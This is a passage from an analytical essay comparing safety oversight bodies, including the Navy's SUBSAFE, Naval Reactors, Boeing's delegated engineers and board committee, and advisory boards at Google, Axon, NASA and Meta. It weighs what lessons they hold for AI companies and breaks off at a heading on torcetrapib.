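The auditors check samples of the work on each submarine and periodically examine how shipyards, contractors and the Navy's headquarters carry out their work. They are independent of the programme manager but not of the Navy. In 2003 the audit office and the technical representative both belonged to the Undersea Warfare Directorate, whose head certified overhauled submarines.

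A submarine also needs regular inspections to stay certified, and only a shipyard can do some of them. USS *Boise* sat idle after returning from a deployment in 2015, and in 2017 it lost its certification to operate submerged (Stars and Stripes, 2026). The Navy's own shipyard had a long backlog. The Navy had spent $800 million on an overhaul that was less than a quarter complete when it decided to retire *Boise* in April 2026.

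Other submarines have waited too. *Navy Readiness*, an August 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO, formerly the General Accounting Office), explains that an attack submarine no longer certified for normal operations must stay at the pier. The Navy lost more than 15,000 operational days and $3.4 billion over ten years to this idle time and to maintenance delays, even though attack submarines are among the assets commanders request most often. These losses reflect poor shipyard management, but they also show that the Navy enforces the certification requirement, which kept *Boise* in port without anyone having to object.

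### SUBSAFE drifted as well

In 1969 the Navy considered letting the submarine USS *Queenfish* operate for an extra year before its overhaul. *SUBSAFE* (Lloyd, 2006), a presentation to NASA's leaders, describes the results of the related inspections as "surprisingly poor". The controls in SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety programme, were less robust than the Navy had thought, so it added regular inspections. By contrast, NASA's managers reacted to bad news about the shuttle's O-rings by working out how much damage they could accept.

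The problem returned in the 1980s. The Navy ordered an evaluation of the whole programme in 1984 and made the audit office a separate organisation in September 1985. After the office's audits found discrepancies, the Navy's Chief Engineer appointed senior experts to investigate. According to Sullivan, they found complacency "fostered by past success" and people who had begun to treat standards as goals. The loss of *Challenger* in January 1986 made the work more urgent.

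This episode is better evidence that SUBSAFE works than its accident record is. The standard slipped much as it had at NASA, but the Navy looked for the problem and found it before losing a submarine. The programme has lasted more than sixty years, although it began with a Navy letter rather than an act of Congress.

### Thirty-two years of false steel tests

The auditors missed a worse case, in which Elaine Thomas, the director of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength and toughness tests on steel castings for submarine hulls. She did this for more than 240 productions of steel, about half of what the foundry made for the Navy, according to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022). The Press Herald dates the fraud from 1985, the year the audit office became independent, to 2017.

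A laboratory employee finally noticed altered test cards in May 2017. The foundry's owner, Bradken, told the Navy about the discrepancies but suggested that they were not fraud. Bradken later admitted that this had hindered the Navy's investigation (Department of Justice, *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations*, 2020). The Navy spent nearly $14 million and 50,000 engineering hours assessing the risk to 30 submarines. The judge who sent Thomas to prison called her offence "a crime of pride and ego" because Thomas had thought she knew better than the people who set the standards.

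SUBSAFE is strict about missing evidence, but a forged record looks complete. An auditor who checks the paperwork will pass it, and only someone who repeats the test or works in the laboratory is likely to notice. The forgeries affected thirty submarines and none sank, probably because the designers had left a safety margin. A submarine's safe return is therefore weak evidence that its certificate was sound, which makes the programme's safety record harder to interpret.

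### Naval Reactors

Admiral Hyman Rickover founded Naval Reactors in 1948 and ran it for almost 34 years. The organisation is part of both the Navy and the Department of Energy, and controls naval nuclear plants from research to disposal. The fleet operates the reactors within limits that Naval Reactors sets. When Rickover retired in 1982, President Reagan protected these powers in an executive order, and Congress later wrote them into law. The director is a four-star admiral with an eight-year term, which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes as a minimum, so a director who refuses a request will probably still be in office when someone makes it again.

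Naval Reactors is an odd model for an independent safety body. It is independent of ships' captains and shipbuilders, but nobody inside it is independent of the director. *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman* (Bowman, 2003), given to Congress, describes safety as "mainstreamed" throughout the organisation rather than assigned to a separate department. As director at the time, Bowman was responsible for both supplying the reactors and their safety. A small group at headquarters checked that colleagues were not "normalizing" threats, but it also reported to him.

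Bowman's engineers worked out which solutions were technically acceptable before they considered cost and schedule. If those solutions needed more money or time, Bowman asked for it. This approach requires a director who wants to ask and a government that usually agrees. Griffin later used a different method at NASA, where he kept engineering and schedule in separate chains of command.

When engineers at Naval Reactors disagree, the staff present both sides to the director in person. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, managers must conduct their own thorough and critical examination when nobody disagrees. The organisation also records the reasons for every technical requirement, so an engineer who wants to relax a limit can find out why it was set.

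### The Aerospace Corporation's letter

The Aerospace Corporation makes no products and does not compete with industry for government contracts. *Statement of Mr. Ray F. Johnson* (Johnson, 2003) describes how the corporation's engineers follow a rocket from the first requirements to the flight. They review thousands of components, procedures and test reports, and check the contractor's results with their own computer models. After the launch, they analyse flight data they collected independently. NASA's engineers had nothing comparable for Starliner.

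Since the late 1970s, an Aerospace vice-president has sent the Air Force a letter before each launch confirming that the rocket is ready. Somebody has to demonstrate that the rocket is fit to fly, and a lack of proof that an anomaly is dangerous is not enough.

The Air Force commander makes the final decision after asking several organisations, including Aerospace, whether they agree, so Aerospace cannot veto a launch by withholding its letter. Its role is formally advisory, although a commander who launched without the letter would presumably have to justify that decision if the rocket failed.

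The Columbia Accident Investigation Board seems too generous in writing that Aerospace was free of all schedule and cost pressure, since the Air Force sponsors the company and works side by side with it. Johnson, an Aerospace vice-president, reported that in the 1990s the government had dismantled some of its oversight too early, particularly engineering support. A review found that this had aggravated the problems behind a series of launch failures. The Air Force and Aerospace then strengthened the oversight again, which suggests that recent accidents are part of what keeps it strong.

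### What the safety figures can prove

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost sixteen submarines to non-combat causes, about one every three years. In the next forty years it lost one, USS *Scorpion*, in 1968. *Scorpion* was not SUBSAFE certified, and Sullivan said the programme would not have prevented her loss. Rear Admiral J. Clarke Orzalli, a former chairman of the SUBSAFE Oversight Committee, wrote that the Navy lost no certified submarine in the programme's first fifty years.

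Lloyd's list of the sixteen makes the contrast less striking. Fourteen sank before 1950 and only two from 1950 to 1963, so the rate had already fallen to about one every seven years. Including *Scorpion*, the Navy lost three submarines in the 54 years from 1950 to 2003. If the danger had stayed constant throughout, the chance of one loss or none in the last forty years would be:

(14/54)³ + 3 × (14/54)² × (40/54) ≈ 0.17

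That is about one in six, too high to rule out luck. The comparison also favours SUBSAFE because the Navy created it in response to a loss, so the "before" period had to end with one. If *Scorpion* does not count because SUBSAFE could not have saved it, the same test should apply to the earlier losses.

Naval Reactors had more than 5,500 reactor years of experience without a reactor accident by 2003. This is an excellent record, but it does not rule out a low accident rate. Under a common statistical rule, after *n* trials without an event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. For Naval Reactors, that is one accident in roughly 1,800 reactor years, or one about every 18 years across the 103 reactors under Bowman.

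Some of the credit for the reactors' safety may belong to their design rather than to the organisation. Bowman described them as simple, conservative and self-regulating, with spare components for key systems. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a 2026 paper, argues that removing hazards through design generally works better than adding redundancy. Perhaps a less impressive organisation could have run the same reactors safely, though Naval Reactors itself insisted on those designs.

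The launch figures are the weakest of the three. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board credited Aerospace's work with cutting the failure rate to 2.9 per cent, compared with 14.6 per cent in the commercial sector. Both numbers came from a 2002 briefing at an Aerospace Corporation forum, and the board did not adjust for differences between the rockets. To use invented numbers, suppose new designs fail 30 per cent of the time and proven ones 3 per cent. A commercial sector that used new designs for 43 per cent of its launches would have a failure rate of about 14.6 per cent, even if independent verification made no difference.

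### Would the models work in a competitive company?

The Navy could leave *Boise* at the pier for years because it has no competitors. An AI company that holds back a model for a few weeks may lose business to a rival. The Navy's own sailors also depend on its submarines, and many of the designers and senior managers go along on sea trials, whereas an AI company's mistakes may mostly hurt outsiders. Some classes of ship stay in service for more than fifty years, which gives the Navy time to benefit from careful work, but AI companies replace their models far more often.

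Stable technology also matters, since inspectors can test a weld against an agreed standard and AI developers have few tests that settled. But SUBSAFE's standard was not settled at the start. *Thresher* was the first submarine of a new class, and the Navy changed the safety criterion 37 times in the programme's first eleven years. A standard can change often and still be strict if people other than the project manager control the changes.

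These favourable conditions do not guarantee safety. NASA had no commercial rival for the shuttle and planned years ahead, yet it lost two shuttles. Those losses are probably the best argument that the Navy's structure helped, although the shuttle was a more experimental craft with thinner margins. NASA later appointed warrant holders much like the Navy's, but the arrangement lasted only about a year. A company under commercial pressure might abandon it even sooner.

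Several features do not require a monopoly or a fifty-year horizon:

- A short list of requirements that the project cannot waive on its own.
- Approval that lapses when the evidence is missing or out of date. Competition makes this more expensive, but a company can still write it into its rules.
- Separate people to set the requirements, run the project and audit the result.
- A written reason for every requirement, which makes it harder to relax one out of ignorance.
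- An obligation to look harder when everybody agrees.
- Reviewers who run some tests themselves. The false steel tests show what can happen when they rely on a supplier's records.

Other features are harder to copy. A company's board could promise its head of safety eight years in the job and later break that promise, whereas federal law protects the director of Naval Reactors. Naval Reactors also relies on senior managers who had spent an average of more than 25 years in the programme, longer than most AI companies have existed.

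Of the three, the Aerospace Corporation's situation is closest to that of a competitive industry, since it evaluates rockets and satellites from rival firms. Outside verification is therefore possible even when builders compete. But the Air Force buys the launches and insists on the checks, while a company selling AI models to millions of customers has no single buyer who can insist on them.

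## Boeing's internal safety bodies

Boeing is the closest precedent for safety oversight inside an AI company. It is a listed company with one main rival, Airbus, and its own employees do much of the work of certifying that its airliners meet government standards. Boeing developed the 737 MAX under heavy pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing then created a safety committee on its board and changed its engineers' reporting lines. Congress and the courts added other remedies.

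### Engineers who sign for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before any airline can fly it. The FAA has too few engineers to check everything, so it delegates part of the work to manufacturers. Under its current system, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a company runs a unit of employees who approve designs, witness tests and inspect parts on the FAA's behalf. The FAA established the system in 2005, and Boeing received its authorisation in 2009. Engineers doing this work act for the FAA and must be independent of the company, but the company pays their salaries and decides on their promotions.

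The fullest account of how this worked on the 737 MAX is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the report relies heavily on Boeing's own e-mails and presentations, which makes its factual claims harder to dismiss than its judgments of Boeing.

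Before 2005, the FAA appointed individual engineers at manufacturers, and each had a contact at the agency. Under ODA, Boeing chose and managed the engineers, and Boeing managers and advisers filtered what they passed on to the FAA's specialists. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that engineers used to know they would "lose our livelihood" if they did not decide as the FAA would, a check the engineer believed no longer existed.

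The FAA's Boeing office had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, to oversee about 1,500 Boeing employees doing delegated work, or more than 60 for each FAA engineer. The agency had intended to delegate low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety for itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX. By November 2016, four months before it certified the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91.

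Delegation is defensible. Aviation regulators around the world use it because a manufacturer's engineers usually know its aircraft best. US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, and the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, still cited that record after both crashes. But a good record with older designs is weak evidence that a new one is safe, and the committee thought the record had made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

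### What Boeing's engineers knew and the FAA did not

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle at which the plane met the air. On both fatal flights this sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down. Boeing had not told pilots that the system existed.

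The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented four instances in which delegated engineers knew something important and apparently did not tell the FAA:

- In 2013 Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training. They planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and a delegated engineer agreed.
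- In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. Four delegated engineers knew about the test.
- In 2016 a delegated engineer asked whether pilots could cope with repeated activation. Boeing made minor adjustments but concluded that the design did not violate any requirement.
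- In 2017 a delegated engineer knew that an alert for disagreement between the plane's two angle sensors did not work on most of the fleet. Boeing went on delivering planes with the fault.

The committee conceded that some of this conduct broke no FAA rule. Delegated engineers had to decide whether a design complied, but had no general duty to report concerns about it. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, said of the plane that "it was compliant and not safe" (Good Morning America). The value of an engineer's power to refuse a signature therefore depends on what the engineer is asked to certify.

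Boeing disputed the committee's account of the 2013 meeting. A Boeing lawyer wrote that the team had agreed to keep calling the system MCAS. The committee answered that the same record limited that name to internal use, with a different description for outsiders. The committee's argument is stronger because the lawyer left out that part of the record.

Even if Boeing's engineers had been more candid, that might not have been enough. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. Some FAA test pilots knew about it but did not tell the other offices.

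A delegated engineer who resisted Boeing also could not count on the FAA's support. FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour over rudder cables on the 737 MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In a survey of the FAA's safety staff, one employee compared meetings with Boeing to bringing "Nerf weapons" to a knife fight.

### The survey on undue pressure

The FAA had reason to worry about the delegated engineers before it certified the 737 MAX. In December 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle 13 FAA enforcement investigations. In some of them, the FAA had found that delegated employees represented Boeing's interests instead of the FAA's. The settlement required the two most senior people in the delegated unit not to advocate for Boeing.

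In November 2016 Boeing surveyed the unit, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. More than 520 members took part. Of those who responded, 39 per cent said they had perceived undue pressure, and 80 per cent of that group had experienced it more than once. Twenty-nine per cent were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. Members mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion from having two roles.

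Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the committee that 97 per cent of survey respondents understood the process for reporting undue pressure. He said competitive pressure never took priority over safety. John Hamilton, then the chief engineer of Boeing's airliner division, said Boeing regularly trained managers in how to treat delegated engineers. He said the FAA had audited Boeing's response to the survey and agreed with it.

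The survey probably reached only about a third of the unit, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. But 39 per cent of 520 is about 200 people, which would be more than one in eight of the roughly 1,500 members even if nobody else felt pressure. Muilenburg's figure is not very reassuring, since engineers can know how to report a manager and still expect to suffer for it.

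### Remedies after the crashes

Boeing's board had been no easier to reach than the regulator. In February 2019, between the two crashes, Ed Pierson, a retired senior manager at the 737 factory, wrote to every director about exhausted workers and poor quality control. According to Pierson, none replied. The committee found no evidence that the factory's problems caused either crash, but Pierson's experience suggests the board had no reliable way to handle safety warnings.

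A temporary board committee studied Boeing's design process from April to August 2019. The board then created the Aerospace Safety Committee, a permanent committee of directors, to oversee the safety of Boeing's products from design to operation. Boeing also put all its engineers under the chief engineer. In 2021 it appointed a chief aerospace safety officer, who reports to the chief engineer, and separated the delegated unit's administration from the design teams and business units. In 2022 it added an ombudsperson to advise the unit's members. These dates come from the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, by a panel that Congress had ordered.

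In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, Congress gave the FAA back the power to approve each delegated engineer at the makers of large airliners, and prohibited supervisors from interfering with the engineers' work. Congress also told the FAA to make manufacturers adopt a safety management system, a set of company-wide procedures for finding and controlling hazards. In September 2022 the FAA issued a policy to protect delegated staff from interference by employers, according to the agency's *Certification Reform Efforts*.

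Boeing's shareholders sued the directors in Delaware, where Boeing is incorporated. They relied on the Caremark doctrine, named after a 1996 case, under which directors can be personally liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring serious risks, or if they ignore the system's warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about contaminated ice cream, Delaware's Supreme Court had treated food safety as "mission critical" to the company, as Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* explains, so the directors had to have a system for monitoring it.

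The Delaware Court of Chancery followed that reasoning in *In re Boeing* on 7 September 2021. Kramer Levin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Allows Caremark Claim to Proceed Against Boeing Directors* describes how the board approved the 737 MAX with market share in mind, without discussing the safety implications. The court refused to dismiss the case, finding that the shareholders' allegations, if true, could make the directors liable. The parties settled later that year, before any trial, for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid.

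The ruling gives directors a personal reason to ask about safety, but their duty is modest. They owe it to the company and its shareholders, not to passengers, and it requires only an honest attempt to set up a monitoring system, even if the system turns out to be ineffective. The law firm Weil Gotshal advised directors that, for litigation, documenting their oversight might matter more than the oversight itself (CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021)). A committee could therefore satisfy a court by meeting on schedule and keeping good minutes, even if it didn't prevent an accident.

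### What the expert panel found

The expert panel began work in March 2023 and published its report in February 2024. Its members came from NASA, the FAA, unions, airlines, manufacturers and universities. One managed the FAA office that oversaw Boeing's certification work. Another, the aerospace engineer Javier de Luis, had lost his sister in the second crash. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven staff surveys and conducted more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees. It made 27 findings and 53 recommendations, with no dissents.

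The panel concluded that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced but not removed the opportunities for interference and retaliation. Managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that decide who is furloughed first. Some delegated engineers reported that their managers' behaviour had changed, or that they had received new assignments they had not asked for. Some barely knew their new supervisors and in practice still reported to the old ones. An engineer's company supervisor also took part in the annual audit of the engineer's work for the FAA.

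Even more seriously, FAA staff told the panel in interviews about cases in which Boeing had reached agreements with FAA managers that overruled both the delegated engineer and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either. Boeing could therefore get around an objection from the engineer whose signature it needed by going to someone more senior at the FAA.

Boeing's reporting channels were not working well either. Its Speak Up portal, launched in 2019, allowed employees to report concerns confidentially, but many doubted that it would protect their identity and preferred to tell their managers. Boeing did not consistently enter the concerns raised with managers into its safety management system. Managers could also investigate reports from within their own chain of command, which made some employees hesitate to raise concerns.

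The panel's evidence was mostly qualitative, and the panel published no figure comparable with the 39 per cent from 2016, so it is impossible to say how much the pressure had eased. Boeing's lawyers had briefed some employees before their interviews, which may have made them more guarded. The panel asked Boeing for measurements showing whether its reforms of the delegated unit had worked, but Boeing supplied none.

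Boeing's safety management system also had a longer history than its executives usually mentioned. In 2009 Boeing told the FAA that it expected only small benefits from adopting one. It promised to adopt one in the 2015 settlement, and the FAA accepted its system in 2020. In 2024 the panel found that important parts of the system were still incomplete, and employees in every kind of job doubted that it would last.

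### The door plug and its aftermath

On 5 January 2024, as the panel was finishing its work, a door plug, which fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the four bolts that hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug to allow a repair and closed it without reinstalling the bolts. Nobody had recorded the removal, so nobody inspected the plug afterwards.

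This failure differed from MCAS because it did not depend on an engineer giving in to pressure. Under the Navy's SUBSAFE programme, a submarine cannot be certified if a record is missing, whereas at Boeing the missing record hid the need for a check. In June 2025 the investigators blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers, and also criticised the FAA's oversight.

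The reforms also did not stop Boeing from seeking exceptions to safety requirements. Weeks after the blowout, when its Aerospace Safety Committee had existed for more than four years, Boeing was still asking the FAA for a safety exemption that would help its next 737 MAX model enter service despite a known defect. Boeing withdrew the request under pressure, Senator Tammy Duckworth said at the hearing recorded in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *FAA Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Report* (2025).

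In response to the expert panel, Boeing said it had taken important steps but had more work to do. The FAA gave it 90 days to produce a plan, instead of the six months the panel had suggested. By September 2024 the agency had accepted all 53 recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone, and said it was tracking each one to completion, but it did not say how many were complete (FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024)).

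A year later the FAA proposed to fine Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one case of the kind the panel had warned about, a Boeing employee outside the unit pressed a delegated employee to sign off on a 737 MAX so that the company could deliver it on time, even though the delegated employee had decided that the plane did not meet the standards.

The FAA nevertheless began to return some of Boeing's authority that same month. It had stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAXs in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. From late September 2025, Boeing's delegated staff and the FAA's inspectors issued them in alternate weeks. In October the FAA raised its limit on 737 MAX production, imposed after the blowout, from 38 a month to 42. No internal Boeing body is known to have restricted production as strongly as the limit of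 38 did.

### A committee that hears and an engineer who signs

The Aerospace Safety Committee and the delegated engineers both exist to protect safety inside Boeing, but they have very different powers.

| Test | Aerospace Safety Committee | Delegated engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Its members are directors, but they depend on managers for most of their information | They act for the FAA, which approves their appointment, but Boeing pays and ranks them |
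| Veto power | It does not approve individual designs or planes, which go ahead unless the board steps in | Consent right over the approvals the FAA has delegated, although FAA managers can overrule them |
| Staying power | It has lasted since 2019, but the board created it and could change it | Federal rules support the system, but experienced engineers are leaving |

The committee has a broader view and can notice when several programmes have the same problem. The board it belongs to can replace the chief executive or pay for more testing. The committee also advises on the safety measures used in executives' bonuses, though product safety made up only about 4 per cent of the annual award for 2022. But it relies on other people to report problems to it. The concerns about MCAS did not get beyond engineers and their colleagues, far below the board, so a committee of directors would probably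 not have heard them either.

A delegated engineer sees the details and can act by withholding a signature, without having to persuade a committee. This also makes the engineer the obvious person to pressure. Boeing's engineers lack the protection that NASA gave its warrant holders, who had a similar right of refusal. NASA headquarters paid for the warrant holders' work, and they could not report to the manager whose request they were judging.

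AI companies can set up a board committee much more easily than they can require an engineer's signature, because the committee does not have to delay a release. But if nobody below the committee can refuse to sign, it may learn about a problem only when managers choose to mention it. A company could send the committee every refusal to sign, along with any attempt to overturn it. The expert panel recommended that FAA managers consult their own oversight team before deciding such a dispute, but it did not ask Boeing to tell its directors.

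## Outside boards and panels

Members of an outside board have careers and incomes elsewhere, so they should be less prone to the divided loyalties of Boeing's delegated engineers. NASA, drug companies and technology firms have all set up such boards, with very uneven results. One board's advice led a company to abandon a potential billion-dollar drug within about a day. Another board lasted nine days and apparently never met. Formal power is a poor guide to a board's influence, since the board that advised against the drug could only make recommendations.

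### Google's nine-day council

The weakest of these boards was Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Walker (2019) announced it on 26 March 2019 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. Its eight members included a behavioural economist, a philosopher and a former US deputy secretary of state. They were to meet four times that year to discuss hard questions about Google's AI products, such as facial recognition. Google planned to publish a summary. The council's job was to make recommendations, according to Reuters' *Google to pull plug on AI ethics council* (2019).

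Within a week, one member had declined the invitation and Google's staff had petitioned against another (Bloomberg, *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*). On 4 April Google ended the council, saying it could not "function as we wanted".

The council collapsed before anyone could test its advice, so it is weak evidence about what outsiders can achieve. It does show how little protected the council from closure, since Google had created it with a blog post and closed it by adding a note at the top of that post.

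### Axon's ethics board

Axon, the company that makes Tasers and most American police body cameras, kept its AI Ethics Board for about four years. The board had twelve members, including academics, lawyers, activists and former police officers. It could only advise, but in 2019 it led Axon to keep facial recognition off its body cameras. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), members also took some credit for Axon's withdrawal of a tool that collected data from social media.

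The board then spent more than a year studying a plan for drones armed with Tasers. In spring 2022 it voted 8–4 against even a narrow pilot program, in which police would use the drone only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. Members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also insisted on the controls a responsible pilot program would need.

On 2 June 2022, less than ten days after a gunman attacked a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much bigger plan to station armed drones in schools and other public places, where AI-powered surveillance would activate them. The board had never considered this use. The board's operating principles required Axon to consult it before such an announcement, and its chair, Barry Friedman, said he "begged" Smith to do so, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*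 (2023). Smith argued that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety (MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022)).

Nine of the twelve members resigned four days later. Axon paused the project at once, and Smith said the company would "further engage with key constituencies" (Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*).

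The pause did not last. By April 2023 Axon was again describing armed robots as a long-term opportunity, and in July it bought a Belgian drone maker, though it had not shipped any Taser drones. It had also replaced the ethics board with a council, led by an Axon executive vice-president, that advises on "a limited number of products per year". The Markup found no public reports from the council, and found that the old board's reports were no longer on Axon's website.

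Axon later returned to facial recognition too. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that could recognise about 7,000 people on watch lists (Daily Herald, *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*). Smith said the technology had become much more accurate since 2019. That may justify changing the policy, since the board had objected partly because the technology was unreliable. But the board that might have checked Axon's evaluations no longer existed, and Friedman wanted Axon to publish them.

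### NASA's safety panel

Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after the Apollo 1 fire, so the NASA Administrator cannot close it on their own authority. The panel reviews safety studies and operating plans and publishes an annual report, but it cannot stop a launch.

The panel was less independent than its origin suggests. Up to four of its nine members could be NASA employees, though few were in the years before 2003, and most of its support staff worked for NASA. Its best-known mistake was approving the shuttle operations contract in 1996. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later said that the panel's "passing grades proved temporary". The panel had reviewed the contract while NASA was still putting it into effect, too early to see the loss of expertise that followed.

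In 2002, before NASA lost *Columbia*, the panel gave a sharper warning that the shuttles would face safety trouble unless NASA's budget grew. Broad and Hulse (2003), in *Experts fired after questioning safety*, reported that NASA then removed five of the panel's nine members and two consultants. Some of those removed thought NASA was trying to suppress their criticism, but NASA said it had changed the panel's charter to bring in younger members. The law that protected the panel did not protect its members from removal.

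After the accident, the investigators and Congress criticised the panel for its lack of influence, according to FlightGlobal. In September 2003 all nine members and both consultants resigned. The chair, Shirley McCarty, wrote that this would give NASA and Congress "the freedom to revitalize the Panel" (NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel members resign* (2003)). One of her colleagues called resigning the "honorable thing" to do, while others complained that NASA had not taken their concerns about the shuttle seriously enough, according to *NASA safety panel members resign* (2003). One member, Art Zygielbaum, said NASA was now neglecting safety flaws on the International Space Station in the same way (NASA Watch).

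NASA named a new panel that November and gave it technical support from the agency's Engineering and Safety Center (Spaceflight Now's *NASA names new safety advisory panel*). The NASA Authorization Act of 2005 changed the panel's duties, requiring it to report every year to Congress as well as to the Administrator, and to examine NASA's management and safety culture. The panel gained no power over launches, and the Administrator still appoints its members.

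The panel has kept publishing reports in the more than twenty years since then, and its members observe NASA's operations directly. Its effect on NASA is harder to judge. When it criticised NASA's handling of Starliner and its technical authorities in February 2026, Administrator Jared Isaacman welcomed the report but said NASA was "already on the path to implementing change" (NASA).

### Resigning together

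If an organisation ignores its advisory board, the members' only remaining sanction is to resign together, which does some damage to the organisation's credibility and alerts outsiders that something is wrong. Nine resignations led Axon to pause its plans after an 8–4 vote had failed to. A lone resignation seems to do much less. Admiral Bernard Kauderer quit NASA's panel in protest when the agency removed his colleagues, but the story made headlines only after *Columbia* broke up.

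Members can use resignation as a sanction only once, and it leaves the organisation free to choose their replacements. Axon replaced the members who resigned with a council under one of its own executives. NASA also chose its new panel, but it had to have one because the law required it and Congress was watching. Members therefore have more to gain from resigning if someone outside the organisation has the power to insist on a successor.

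Resignations also remove the people who know most about the problem. Former members of Axon's board wrote a critical report on armed drones in January 2023, but they had lost the access to unreleased products that had made their advice valuable.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, then called Facebook, gave its Oversight Board the power to decide whether a post stays up or comes down, and the company must comply unless doing so would break the law. Each decision applies to the post under review and, where practical, to identical copies. The board can only make recommendations on wider policy, but Meta must respond to them publicly within 60 days.

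Facebook, now Meta, took unusual care to make its Oversight Board independent. The company chose a few initial members, who helped select the others, and the board was then to lead the selection of later members, according to Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019). Meta says it cannot fire members, and bars its employees and their spouses from joining. It funds the board through a trust and cannot take the money back. The company promised the trust $130 million in 2019 and later another $150 million, according to the Oversight Board.

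The board's binding power is narrow. In 2024 users and Meta submitted 558,235 appeals, and the board issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals. Its recommendations can affect more posts, because a rule change applies to every post the rule covers. Meta began to label AI-generated images and videos, for example, after the board recommended it. According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), Meta has carried out, is working on or says it already follows 74 per cent of the board's 317 recommendations. That measure is generous, since published evidence showed that Meta had fully carried out only 60 of them, or 19 per cent, and partly carried out another 47. It had declined, omitted or reframed 72.

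On 7 January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct, cut back automated enforcement and said it would replace professional fact-checking in the United States with Community Notes, in which users add context to misleading posts. The changes affected far more speech than all the board's rulings combined, but the board had no power to delay them. The board at first welcomed parts of the new approach. Tech Policy Press' *How Meta Turned Its Back on Human Rights* called this response an "ill-considered quasi-endorsement".

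The Oversight Board gave its considered response in April 2025 in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*. It objected that Meta had acted "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", without showing whether it had assessed the effects on human rights. The board made 17 recommendations, including that Meta assess those effects and compare Community Notes with fact-checking. It also ordered Meta to take down five posts, three of which encouraged violence during riots in Britain. That order was binding, but Meta's new policy stayed in force.

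The board had somewhat more influence over Meta's next step. In 2026 it advised Meta on how to introduce Community Notes outside the United States, and in September Meta prepared to test them in 16 Latin American countries. The Oversight Board (2026) acknowledged that Meta was following its advice to test carefully before expanding. But Meta had not yet sent the report the board wanted on the criteria for moving from a test to a full launch. Without criteria agreed beforehand, Meta can decide what counts as success after seeing the results. According to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026), the tests could lead Meta to drop its fact-checking programme.

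The trust has not made the board financially secure, because an irrevocable trust protects money already paid but does not oblige Meta to pay more. Meta added $30 million in 2024. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that the company had cut the board's funding, planned further cuts and might stop paying after 2028. Meta was also referring fewer cases and policy questions to the board. A month later, Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta would fund the board through 2028. The new contribution was $13 million, according to heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*.

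### The committee that stopped torcetrapib

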